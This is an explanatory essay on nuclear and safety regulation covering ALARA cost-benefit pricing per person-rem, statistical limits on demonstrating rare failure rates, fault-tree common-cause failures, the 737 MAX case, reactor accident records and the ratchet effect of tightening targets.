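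The vagueness of "gross" is costly for British industry. The government, the nuclear industry and its regulators accept in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a report on Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists refining the guidance on gross disproportion among its points for the regulator. A fixed factor would be easier to apply, but it would let an operator stop at that figure even when the risk to one group was unusually high, which the 1949 judgment does not allow.

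### The price of a person-rem

The NRC gets its dollar figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the chance that one rem causes a death. The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $9 million. This measure applies only to small risks spread over many people, since nobody would accept $9 million for certain death. For the same reason, the NRC does not use its dollar figure for doses large enough to kill someone soon after exposure.

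Economists estimate the payment mainly from wages, by measuring how much more dangerous jobs pay than similar safer ones. The NRC lists several reasons for caution, including that accident statistics are incomplete and that researchers cannot measure everything that affects pay. People who stay calm in danger may also be more productive, and an employer who pays them more for their skill will appear to be paying for the risk. The alternative is to ask people directly, but they struggle to say what a one-in-100,000 change in risk is worth to them. A review of labour-market studies in several countries found values from $200,000 to $69 million. The NRC averaged the figures that the Department of Transportation and EPA were using, $9.3 million and $8.7 million in 2014 dollars, instead of attempting its own study.

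The second number is the cancer risk coefficient, which EPA puts at 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. The NRC has done the multiplication twice:

1995: $3 million × 7.3/10,000 = $2,190, rounded to $2,000

2022: $9 million × 5.8/10,000 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

The price more than doubled even though the coefficient fell. The coefficient fell partly because the 1995 one included an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm, while the present one covers only deaths. The whole price increase came from a higher value of a statistical life, not from any new evidence that radiation is more dangerous.

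The NRC gives a range of $2,600 to $7,800 for testing how much a decision depends on the price. The shield fails across that range, because it needs a price of at least $10,000. But the range allows for a 50 percent error in only one of the price's two inputs. EPA's coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 10 per 10,000, and the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life is $5.3 million to $13.2 million. Multiplying the two low ends gives about $1,500, and the two high ends give $13,200, at which the shield would pass. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a decision to reject the shield is less secure than the NRC's range implies.

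The $5,200 figure is also in 2014 dollars. The NRC's method raises it each year for inflation and real income growth, and inflation alone would now take it above $7,000. But the NRC's proposal to remove the ALARA duty gives the unadjusted $5,200 as an example of a reasonable cost, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026).

### Fifty years of $1,000

In 1975 the NRC adopted an interim price of $1,000 per person-rem, which it used for two decades. Nobody had calculated that price in this way. At a 1974 hearing on routine releases from reactors, the published estimates ranged from $10 to $980. The Commission found no consensus among them and chose a figure just above the top of the range.

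The interim measure of $1,000 is still in the regulation on the design of reactor filters, and the NRC has never adjusted it for inflation. The NRC now uses $5,200 for almost everything else, which is only slightly higher in real terms, because $1,000 in 1975 bought about as much as $4,400 in 2014. At $5,200, the second charcoal bed described earlier would be worth its cost, but the filter regulation lets the owner leave it out.

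The fixed price of $1,000 per person-rem also came to imply a lower value for a life as scientists raised their estimates of the danger, although nobody had decided to value workers or neighbours less. In the late 1970s, the usual estimate was one cancer death per 10,000 person-rem, so the price meant paying $10 million per death prevented. At EPA's present coefficient, it means paying about $1.7 million.

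The price also came to cover fewer kinds of loss. In 1985 the NRC's staff treated $1,000 as covering all losses outside the plant, including property damage. In 1995 they limited the new $2,000 to health effects and began to estimate property losses separately. Two analyses that both use the NRC's value may therefore have counted different harms.

### How ALARA left the American safety goals

ALARA began as a rule about routine doses, but the NRC came close to applying it to accidents as well. In its 1980 trial proposal, the ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee, wanted a plant that already met the risk limits to keep making improvements as long as they were cheap enough. According to the NRC, the committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death. For property and other economic losses, it would have required spending up to twice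 the expected saving, a disproportion factor of two, because some of the damage was hard to quantify.

The industry's Atomic Industrial Forum proposed $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. For cancer deaths, this was in effect the same price as the ACRS's. The forum reasoned that money spent on reactors should buy about as much safety as the same money spent elsewhere. It wanted the test applied only to changes to plants that already had a permit or licence.

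The Commission's draft of February 1982 required risks to society to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and proposed $1,000 per person-rem for judging improvements that would take a plant's risk below the numerical guidelines. In the trial policy of 1983, the Commission kept the $1,000 figure but dropped the ALARA wording. It now told staff to use the cost test mainly where a plant missed one of the goals, and to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met them all.

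Suppose a filter would avert accident doses for $500 per person-rem at a plant that already meets every goal. Under the 1982 draft, the filter was worth having because it cost half the guideline price. Under the 1983 policy, nobody needed to do that calculation, because the search for cheap improvements now ended once a plant met the goals.

The final policy of 1986 has no cost guideline. Commenters had proposed values from $100 to more than $1,000, and those who thought $1,000 too low offered no alternative figure. The NRC says it deleted the guideline because of this disagreement. The ACRS had also come to fear that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions. Removing the figure did little to prevent that, because the NRC's staff kept using $1,000 to judge new requirements until 1995. The deletion did, however, end any general duty on operators whose plants met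 the goals to look for cheap ways to make them safer.

NASA later made the opposite choice for spacecraft. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) describe two separate requirements for crewed missions. The design must meet a minimum level of safety, and it must also be "as safe as reasonably practicable", however safe it already is. They argue that accepting a given level of safety is ethically problematic if somebody could easily improve it. The drawback is that a designer never reaches a number at which the work is finished, and they acknowledge that what counts as reasonable has no sharp boundary and requires judgement.

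### How the procedure goes wrong

Many operators put a far higher price on averting a rem than the NRC does. Skilled workers are scarce, and a welder who has used up a year's permitted dose has to be replaced, so averting a rem saves labour as well as protecting health. In 2022, the NRC called these valid considerations and expected operators to go on using the higher figures. Four years later, it cited the same figures as evidence that "reasonable" had become too subjective, because they vary widely and generally exceed its own.

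The operator's records can show which description fits. In the earlier example, a plant that used $35,000 per person-rem would buy the remote-controlled tool. If its procedure divides the $35,000 into $5,200 for health and $29,800 for replacement labour, the plant has made an ordinary business decision, and it would be wrong to count the tool's whole cost as radiation protection. If the procedure gives the $35,000 without explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the plant is saving labour, avoiding arguments with inspectors or copying a neighbouring plant's figure.

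A different failure occurs when people read "reasonable" as "possible". The NRC complains that operators gradually came to be expected to use any available means of reducing dose, whether or not it was reasonable. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has said much the same, and some critics add that this raises the cost of reactors. *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the duty, but also reports that the balancing has weakened and that the NRC's own decision records do not always show how it weighed dose, cost and feasibility.

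The drift is probably real, since people on both sides of the argument describe it. How common it is remains unclear, because the NRC relies mostly on its own regulatory experience. The law did not require it. In 2021 the NRC told petitioners that compliance does not depend on reaching the lowest possible dose or using every possible method, and it still holds that view. The sign of this failure in an operator's files is a list of measures that were all adopted. A planner who has really weighed costs will have rejected at least one measure, and the file will show what it would have cost.

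Joslin and colleagues propose a repair in which the operator first finds all the options whose benefits justify their costs, then chooses the one with the lowest dose. This rule can lead to a different choice from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a thin shield costs $5,000 and averts 3 person-rem, while a thick one costs $20,000 and averts 4. At $5,200 per person-rem, their benefits are $15,600 and $20,800, so both pass and the rule selects the thick one. But the thick shield costs $15,000 more and averts only one more person-rem, which is nearly three times the $5,200 value. The rule therefore implicitly applies a disproportion factor, whose size depends on which options are on the list. That may be acceptable as a deliberate preference for safety, but an operator who wants to stop when further reductions are no longer worth their cost has to compare each option with the next cheaper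 one.

They are more convincing when they separate the procedure from the science of low doses. ALARA requires some estimate of the harm per rem, but that estimate doesn't have to come from the linear model. If low doses turned out to be half as dangerous as EPA assumes, the price per rem would fall to $2,600 and the planner would stop reducing doses sooner. If a safe dose were proven, the price per rem below it would be zero.

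The procedure can also fail in the other direction, when an operator uses it to avoid spending money. Nobody seems to have documented how often this happens, but it is easy to inflate a cost. Suppose that $25,000 of the steel shield's $40,000 cost comes from lost electricity sales while the plant is shut down to fit it. If the crew could fit the shield during the next refuelling, when the reactor is off anyway, the true cost is $15,000 and the shield passes even without a disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* therefore sets out what an operator should and should not count. A reviewer should check whether the operator has charged a shutdown to a single measure, or priced a luxury version where a plain one would do.

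Grouping measures together has the same effect. As a package, the three measures in the example cost $196,000 and avert 12 person-rem, or about $16,300 per person-rem. The package fails the cost-benefit test even if the operator must spend up to three times the benefit, so the rehearsal is rejected along with the expensive tool, although it costs only $2,000 per person-rem. If costs are given only for packages, that is a reason to ask for separate figures for each measure.

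The most serious misuse is to justify dropping a precaution that comparable sites already take because a calculation shows it costs too much. British regulators expect an operator to start from established good practice and to use calculations mainly to decide what to add. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, covers cost-benefit analysis in an appendix. A chemical site might, like similar sites, keep a second operator in the control room at night, for £60,000 a year. If the site estimates that this prevents 0.005 deaths a year, the benefit is worth £5,000 at HSE's 2001 benchmark. The cost is 12 times the benefit, which exceeds even the factor of ten for high risks to the public, and a manager could present this as proof that the post is unnecessary.

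But the assessment includes only the accidents its analyst thought of, and sites may have adopted the second operator because of accidents nobody had foreseen. The calculation therefore leaves out the accidents against which the practice is most useful. Such a file usually compares the precaution with doing nothing and never mentions what similar sites do. Even if the manager's figures are all correct, the inspector should still ask why everyone else pays for the second operator.

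## Showing that a target has been met

When a target concerns failures too rare to observe at one plant or on one aircraft, the operator has three kinds of evidence: the operating record of similar equipment, tests before service, and a calculation such as a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Stricter targets require longer records and tests, which soon take too long to be practical. A calculation can produce any number, however small, but it is hard to know whether to believe the result.

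### Three divided by n

Suppose a device has the same unknown chance p of failing in each trial, and it gets through n trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

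If a system's true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For an emergency generator that starts 300 times out of 300, the bound is therefore one failure in 100 starts. Its true rate may be far lower, but 300 starts are too few to show that. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

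| Target | Failure-free experience needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | About three weeks, at one test a minute |
| One core melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 72 years, with all of today's 415 reactors |
| One failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 38 years, with all the world's commercial jets |

The aviation figure is for a failure condition that every jet in the world shares. A single type with 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century of failure-free flying, and a fleet of 100 would need 10,000 years. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. If the manufacturer changes the part after ten years, the failure-free hours so far were flown with the old part, and someone has to justify counting them towards the new one.

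A short record without accidents proves little about safety, as in the case of the Space Shuttle. Before the Challenger accident of January 1986, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which gives an upper bound on the risk of one loss in eight flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about one in 100,000, while working engineers' estimates were closer to one in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. Earlier rockets had failed about once in 25 launches.

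NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, with a 95 percent interval from about one in 560 to one in 19. The engineers' estimate falls inside that interval, and the managers' was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The 24 flights without a loss could not settle the disagreement, because they were compatible with both figures. The record of earlier rockets was better evidence, and it supported the engineers' estimate.

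### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

Software fails when it receives a combination of inputs that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure that rate. Their example was a flight computer that is allowed to fail, on average, once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average to appear. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and they thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

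Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs would still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli examined data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

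*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why later bugs take so long to find. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new bug, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

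They also concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program should, after it has run for t hours without failing, give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, and even odds are a much weaker standard than 95 percent confidence. If an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and claims it will run for a million, nearly all of the confidence in that claim must come from something other than the test.

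One such source is the developer's record, but it helps very little. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten proved extremely reliable, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being as good. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it is not as good is far too large to support a claim of one in a billion.

Another source is redundancy. Three teams can write the same program separately and the computers vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could be as high as one in 100. The measured reliability of each version is the same in both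 cases, so the millionfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about independence.

Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. The experiment could detect this because the programs were fairly unreliable. For very reliable programs, a test of any practical length would produce no joint failures, whether or not the versions were independent.

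Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a day and a tester can run through ten inputs a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. This helps with equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, but not with flight controls, which take in new readings at least ten times a second.

### What certifiers accept instead

Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's figure of one in a billion left out software faults. The standard for aircraft software at the time set no number for them because no available method could estimate the chance of such a fault with enough confidence. It told developers which practices to follow and what to document. In their short follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall paraphrasing this position: a very low failure rate is necessary, but since nobody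 can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admit that some people called this a caricature.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that showing extreme reliability this way is very difficult.

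British nuclear regulators were more candid and limited what anyone may claim. Under their guidelines of the early 1990s, an analyst could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure by running 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. A plant that needs a stricter figure has to add a separate safety system. The protection system at Sizewell B could fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and by 2011 the limit for a proposed British EPR reactor was once in a billion. If software can be relied on only to one failure in 10,000 demands, meeting the EPR limit requires different equipment to reduce failures by another factor of 100,000, and a convincing argument that the two will not fail together.

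Designers can make that argument easier. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend using few interacting parts and keeping their interactions simple, so that an analyst can model how they fail. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making small changes to proven designs and putting safety functions in separate, simple units. These are good practices, but nobody knows what failure rate they achieve. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry still did not collect the evidence, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

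By then, fast computers could simulate far more testing than in 1993, which shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the accuracy of the simulator. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator misrepresents the plant in a way that matters, no number of simulated demands handled without failure can give more than about 99 percent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the impossibility of proving a number is no evidence that certifying software without one is good enough. Other engineers had concluded from their work that certifying without a number must be right.

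### A small fault tree

When records and tests can't show that a target has been met, engineers calculate the probability of an accident. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of the failures if any one of them is enough, and multiplies them if all must happen together.

As an invented example, a reactor loses its main cooling once in ten years. It has three emergency pumps, and any one of them can cool it. A pump fails if its motor does not start, its valve sticks shut or its power supply is dead:

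one pump fails: 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.01

all three fail: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

core damage: 0.1 a year × 0.000001 = one in 10 million years

This is a thousand times better than the American benchmark of one in 10,000. But the multiplication is right only if the pumps fail for unrelated reasons. They may stand in the same basement, and the same technician may service all three on the same afternoon with the same wrong part. Suppose that 5 percent of pump failures have a cause that disables all three:

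all three fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

core damage: 0.1 a year × 0.0005 = one in 20,000 years

Core damage is now 500 times as frequent, although each pump is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth pump of the same kind would improve the first answer a hundredfold but leave the second almost unchanged. A pump of a different make in another building would improve the second much more. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the site's emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power.

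The 5 percent figure therefore matters more than anything else in the tree, and it is the hardest to measure. By the rule of three, an analyst needs 60 recorded pump failures, none of them shared, to show that the shared fraction is below 5 percent. A plant that tests three pumps monthly would see a failure about every three years, so it would need more than 160 years to record 60. To meet a target of one in 100,000, the shared fraction would have to be under 1 percent, and showing that would take 300 failures, again with none shared. Analysts pool data from many plants to get that many failures, but they then have to assume that the other plants' basements resemble the one at the plant they are studying.

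### The pilots of the 737 MAX

These calculations also assign probabilities to what people will do. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault and correct it within seconds. On that assumption, Boeing classed the failure in normal flight as "major", for which the guidance allows a probability of one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures therefore did not apply, and MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

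In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two aircraft while other alarms were sounding. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement but had not simulated a failed sensor with all the alerts it would cause.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on the pilots. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and crews then lose control one time in 10,000, the result is the target rate of one catastrophe in a billion hours. If crews lose control half the time, the rate is one in 200,000 hours, or 5,000 times the target. Better sensor data would not have revealed the error, because it was in the estimate of how often crews would lose control.

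### Five damaged reactors in 20,000 reactor-years

Nuclear power has enough history for a rough check of the calculations. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives figures that imply about 19,000 reactor-years of experience. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 operating reactors, which add more than 400 reactor-years each year, so the total is now about 20,000. The ages in the International Atomic Energy Agency's table *Age Distribution* imply that roughly 13,500 of these come from reactors still in operation and the rest from closed ones.

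There are five well-known cases of severe core damage in commercial power reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is one case per 4,000 reactor-years. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they can also be counted as one accident, which gives a rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years or so.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Observed rate: one in | 95 percent interval: one in |
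|---|---|---|---|
| Melts including experimental reactors | 10 | 1,900 | 4,000 to 1,000 |
| Damaged commercial reactors | 5 | 4,000 | 12,300 to 1,700 |
| Separate commercial accidents | 3 | 6,700 | 32,000 to 2,300 |
| Separate accidents since Chernobyl | 1 | 16,500 | 650,000 to 3,000 |

The intervals treat the events in each row as independent, so the interval for five damaged reactors is too narrow. The count is also debatable in borderline cases, since a small amount of fuel melted in a few early power reactors, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France.

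The benchmark of one in 10,000 lies inside the interval in every row except the first. If the world's reactors had an accident rate exactly at the benchmark, they would have had two accidents by now on average, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. So the record is some evidence that reactors as a group have missed that target, but not enough to show it.

The plants' own estimates are much lower. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects core damage frequencies for 26 American and 11 Japanese reactors of the same generation. The American average is about one in 42,000 and the Japanese average about one in 400,000. Both averages cover only accidents that start inside the plant at full power, and leave out earthquakes, tsunamis and floods.

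Three Mile Island and Chernobyl started inside the plant, so they are the accidents to compare with the estimates, although Chernobyl's reactor was at low power. If every reactor in history had matched the American average, the expected number of such accidents would have been about 0.5, and the chance of two or more would have been about 8 percent. At the Japanese average, that chance would have been about one in 800. These odds don't prove the estimates wrong, because the estimates describe today's plants, not those of the 1970s. But anyone who believes the Japanese figure has to believe that today's plants are far safer than those in the historical record.

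Figures for new designs are even lower. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana on the manufacturers' claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for the EPR and one in two million for the Westinghouse AP1000. Confirming the EPR figure from the operating record would take 4.8 million reactor-years without such an accident, or more than 11,000 years with a fleet the size of today's.

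### Is the pooled count fair to today's plants?

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that such calculations gave much lower accident rates than simple division did, and that they had not predicted the accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) is a reply written for the NRC. George Apostolakis, the commissioner who started the project, was concerned that the first criticism rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are for.

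The argument against pooling is that the older accidents happened in reactors unlike today's. Visualizing Energy points out that most of the ten melts it lists came in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors, and that designs, operation and regulation have changed a great deal since. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, also separates commercial reactors from experimental and military ones. Separating out the experimental reactors is reasonable, because some of them existed to find out what would go wrong.

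By contrast, Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years after Fukushima, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, though the finding on learning varied with the list of accidents they used. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a larger dataset of nuclear accidents and incidents that cost more than $20 million. The rate of these events per plant fell from the 1950s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl, but then levelled off at two or three per 1,000 plant-years. This supports the industry's claim that it has improved, but not a claim that it is still improving.

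A summary of the same line of work, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), gives a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors running. This works out at one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. That rate is lower than the pooled rate of core damage, as expected, because most core damage would cost less than Fukushima.

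An analyst can make the count fairer by leaving out old designs, but this quickly reduces the evidence. Counting only from Chernobyl onwards leaves one accident, and an interval that runs from a third as safe as the benchmark to 65 times safer. The pooled count is too crude to judge a particular new plant, but it is a useful check on the industry's claims as a whole because it includes accidents that no analyst had thought of. The argument that engineers have since corrected the causes deserves some credit, but people could have made it just as sincerely in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident.

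### Why the number is not a condition of the licence

American regulators use PRA widely, but never as the sole basis for a decision. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed". In 1985 it drew on the owners' assessments when it allowed the Indian Point plants near New York to keep running, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA throughout its work. Siu and colleagues say such decisions involve uncertainty because the accidents that matter are too rare to provide much data and because the plants differ from one another.

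The estimates also change even when the plant stays the same. Holmberg and Knochenhauer (2009), in *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*, report that results can shift a great deal, mostly upwards, as analysts add more kinds of accident, more detail and newer data. If meeting the target were a licence condition, a plant could breach its licence because its analysts had improved their work. Some countries do make the target binding for new plants, whose designs can still be changed.

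The NRC therefore requires physical barriers whatever the result of the calculation. According to the NRC, the policy goes back to 1956, when its predecessor told Congress in a letter that public safety depended on recognising possible accidents, making them improbable, and containing any that happened anyway. In an ordinary reactor the fuel sits inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside a containment building. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material, even though nobody had predicted that particular accident. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building.

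The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out five principles for owners who want to use a PRA to justify changing a licensed American plant. The plant must still comply with the regulations, keep its layers of defence and keep adequate safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the results. The calculated frequency is mainly used to show that the increase in risk is small. Even with a very low core damage frequency, an owner would not get permission to leave out the containment.

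This approach may require some equipment that does very little for safety. Barriers can also fail from a shared cause, just as pumps can. But a fixed requirement and a calculation tend to go wrong in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

### Signs that an estimate has been fitted to its target

*A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which plant owners, perhaps without realising it, tailor their assessments to meet a strict target of one in a million. The paper adds that Japan's regulator mostly comments on these assessments in general terms and does not verify them independently. A reader can look for several signs of such tailoring.

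A result just under the target is suspicious, especially if several plants have one. It is also suspicious if the first calculation missed the target and every later revision lowered the result, because honest revisions mostly raise it. Holmberg and Knochenhauer suggest one innocent explanation, that a target encourages analysts to replace needlessly pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones. The reviewer should check whether the analysts looked equally hard for optimistic assumptions.

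The input data can also be a reason to doubt an estimate. Narukawa and colleagues found that Japanese failure rates for several important components, including emergency generators and pumps, tended to be lower than American ones, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Japanese equipment may in fact be that much more reliable, and some Japanese rates were higher. Safety equipment added since Fukushima explains some of the gap between the two countries' estimated core damage frequencies, but one such facility reduces the frequency only by a factor of about two. They conclude that a low frequency reflects the data and modelling choices behind it and is not a direct measure of safety.

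The reviewer should then find the two or three numbers that most affect the result, often the fraction of failures that share a cause or the probability of human error. The final figure has little support if the analyst has no data for these numbers, or multiplies the probabilities of several human errors as though they were independent when the same tired crew could make them all. It also has little support if it leaves out a hazard that the target includes, such as flooding at a coastal plant. On the 737 MAX, the decisive judgement was the severity class, which determined the target before anyone calculated a frequency.

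A single figure with no range is another warning sign. In the pump example, raising the shared fraction from 1 percent to 10 percent raises the frequency of core damage from about one in 100,000 years to one in 10,000. An analyst who reports only the first figure hides that the plant might barely meet the American benchmark. A reviewer can ask the analyst to rerun the calculation with the shared fraction at 10 percent, which takes a few minutes once the model exists.

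## How targets change the incentive to improve

A company that reduces its emissions or its workers' radiation doses also shows the regulator that a reduction was possible. If the regulator then tightens the requirement, the company may regret the reduction. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### A profitable improvement that nobody makes

Suppose a reactor's owner is planning for the next two years. The maintenance crew receives 100 person-rem a year, exactly the regulator's limit. A faster welding method would cut the dose to 80 and save the owner $40,000 a year, because the work takes fewer hours. Whenever the plant's dose for a year is below the limit, the regulator sets the next year's limit 10 person-rem below that dose. Otherwise, the limit stays at 100. Getting from 80 to 70 would take a remote-controlled tool that costs $150,000 a year.

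| Requirement | Owner's choice | Dose in year 1 | Dose in year 2 | Total dose | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | Improve at once | 80 | 80 | 160 | $80,000 |
| Tightens after success | Improve at once | 80 | 70 | 150 | −$70,000 |
| Tightens after success | Wait until year 2 | 100 | 80 | 180 | $40,000 |

Under the tightening requirement, the owner does best by delaying the new method. The regulator hoped for a total of 150 person-rem but gets 180. If it had promised not to tighten the requirement, the total would have been 160. The new method would have paid for itself, so an analyst who looked only at its costs and benefits would have expected the owner to adopt it immediately.

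Martin Weitzman (1980) worked out the general case in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. He had in mind the managers of factories in planned economies, who earned a bonus for beating a target and then received a higher one. Suppose the bonus is b for each unit above the target, the next target rises by a fraction λ of the excess, and the manager discounts the future at a rate r per period. An extra unit today earns b, but it also raises the next target by λ and later targets by shrinking amounts. Subtracting the discounted value of those losses leaves

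effective reward = b ÷ (1 + λ/r)

If the target moves by half of any excess at each annual review and the manager discounts at 10 percent a year, the effective reward falls to b ÷ 6, even though the bonus on paper is unchanged. If reviews come every five years, the discount rate per period is about 61 percent and the effective reward is about 55 percent of b.

Infrequent reviews therefore protect the incentive to improve, but they leave an easy target in place for longer. A regulator can also base each plant's requirement on the results of other plants, since one plant among many has little effect on the average. This works less well for the best performer if the regulator uses that plant's results as the rule for everyone else.

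### A target with room to spare

A target that everybody already meets easily has no ratchet, but it gives nobody a reason to improve. One example is the NRC's constraint on radioactive air emissions, under which emissions from many of the sites it licenses should give the most exposed neighbour no more than 0.01 rem a year. The NRC cites EPA studies of 412 facilities, which found that most gave doses of no more than 0.001 rem, a few came close to 0.01, and none exceeded it.

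A facility at 0.001 rem could emit ten times as much without reaching the constraint. Something else must be keeping its emissions down, such as filters it needs anyway or the ALARA duty. The constraint is still useful for catching a plant whose filters have failed, but a regulator can't cite it as the reason for the low average. The same is true of the 5 rem limit for reactor workers, whose average measurable dose is a fiftieth of the limit.

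ALARA exists to keep some pressure on operators in this situation. The main complaint against it is that the pressure never ends.

### The case against ALARA

Jack Devanney, an engineer who co-founded the reactor company ThorCon, makes the best-known version of this complaint in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). He argues that regulators treat a protective measure as reasonable if a nuclear plant can pay for it and still compete with other power sources. Suppose electricity from coal costs $60 per megawatt-hour and nuclear electricity costs $50. Regulators can then require protection that adds up to $10 per megawatt-hour. If an engineer cuts the cost of nuclear electricity to $40, they can require up to $20. On this argument, nuclear power never ends up much cheaper than its rivals, so the industry has little reason to reduce its costs.

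In Weitzman's terms, λ is 1, because the requirement tightens enough to use up all of each improvement. With yearly reviews and a discount rate of 10 percent, a cost saving would be worth an eleventh of its face value to the company that made it. The argument would also explain why American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, when oil and coal prices rose and left more room for spending on safety.

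Something like this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a planner knows that a shield costs $30,000 more than the dose reduction is worth, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an inspector will disagree and start a dispute costing $500,000. The expected cost of the dispute is $50,000, so the planner buys the shield. The next inspector sees it and asks why another plant doesn't have one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry's main complaint has been that "reasonable" is subjective and that licensees have had to meet requirements that the safety case does not justify.

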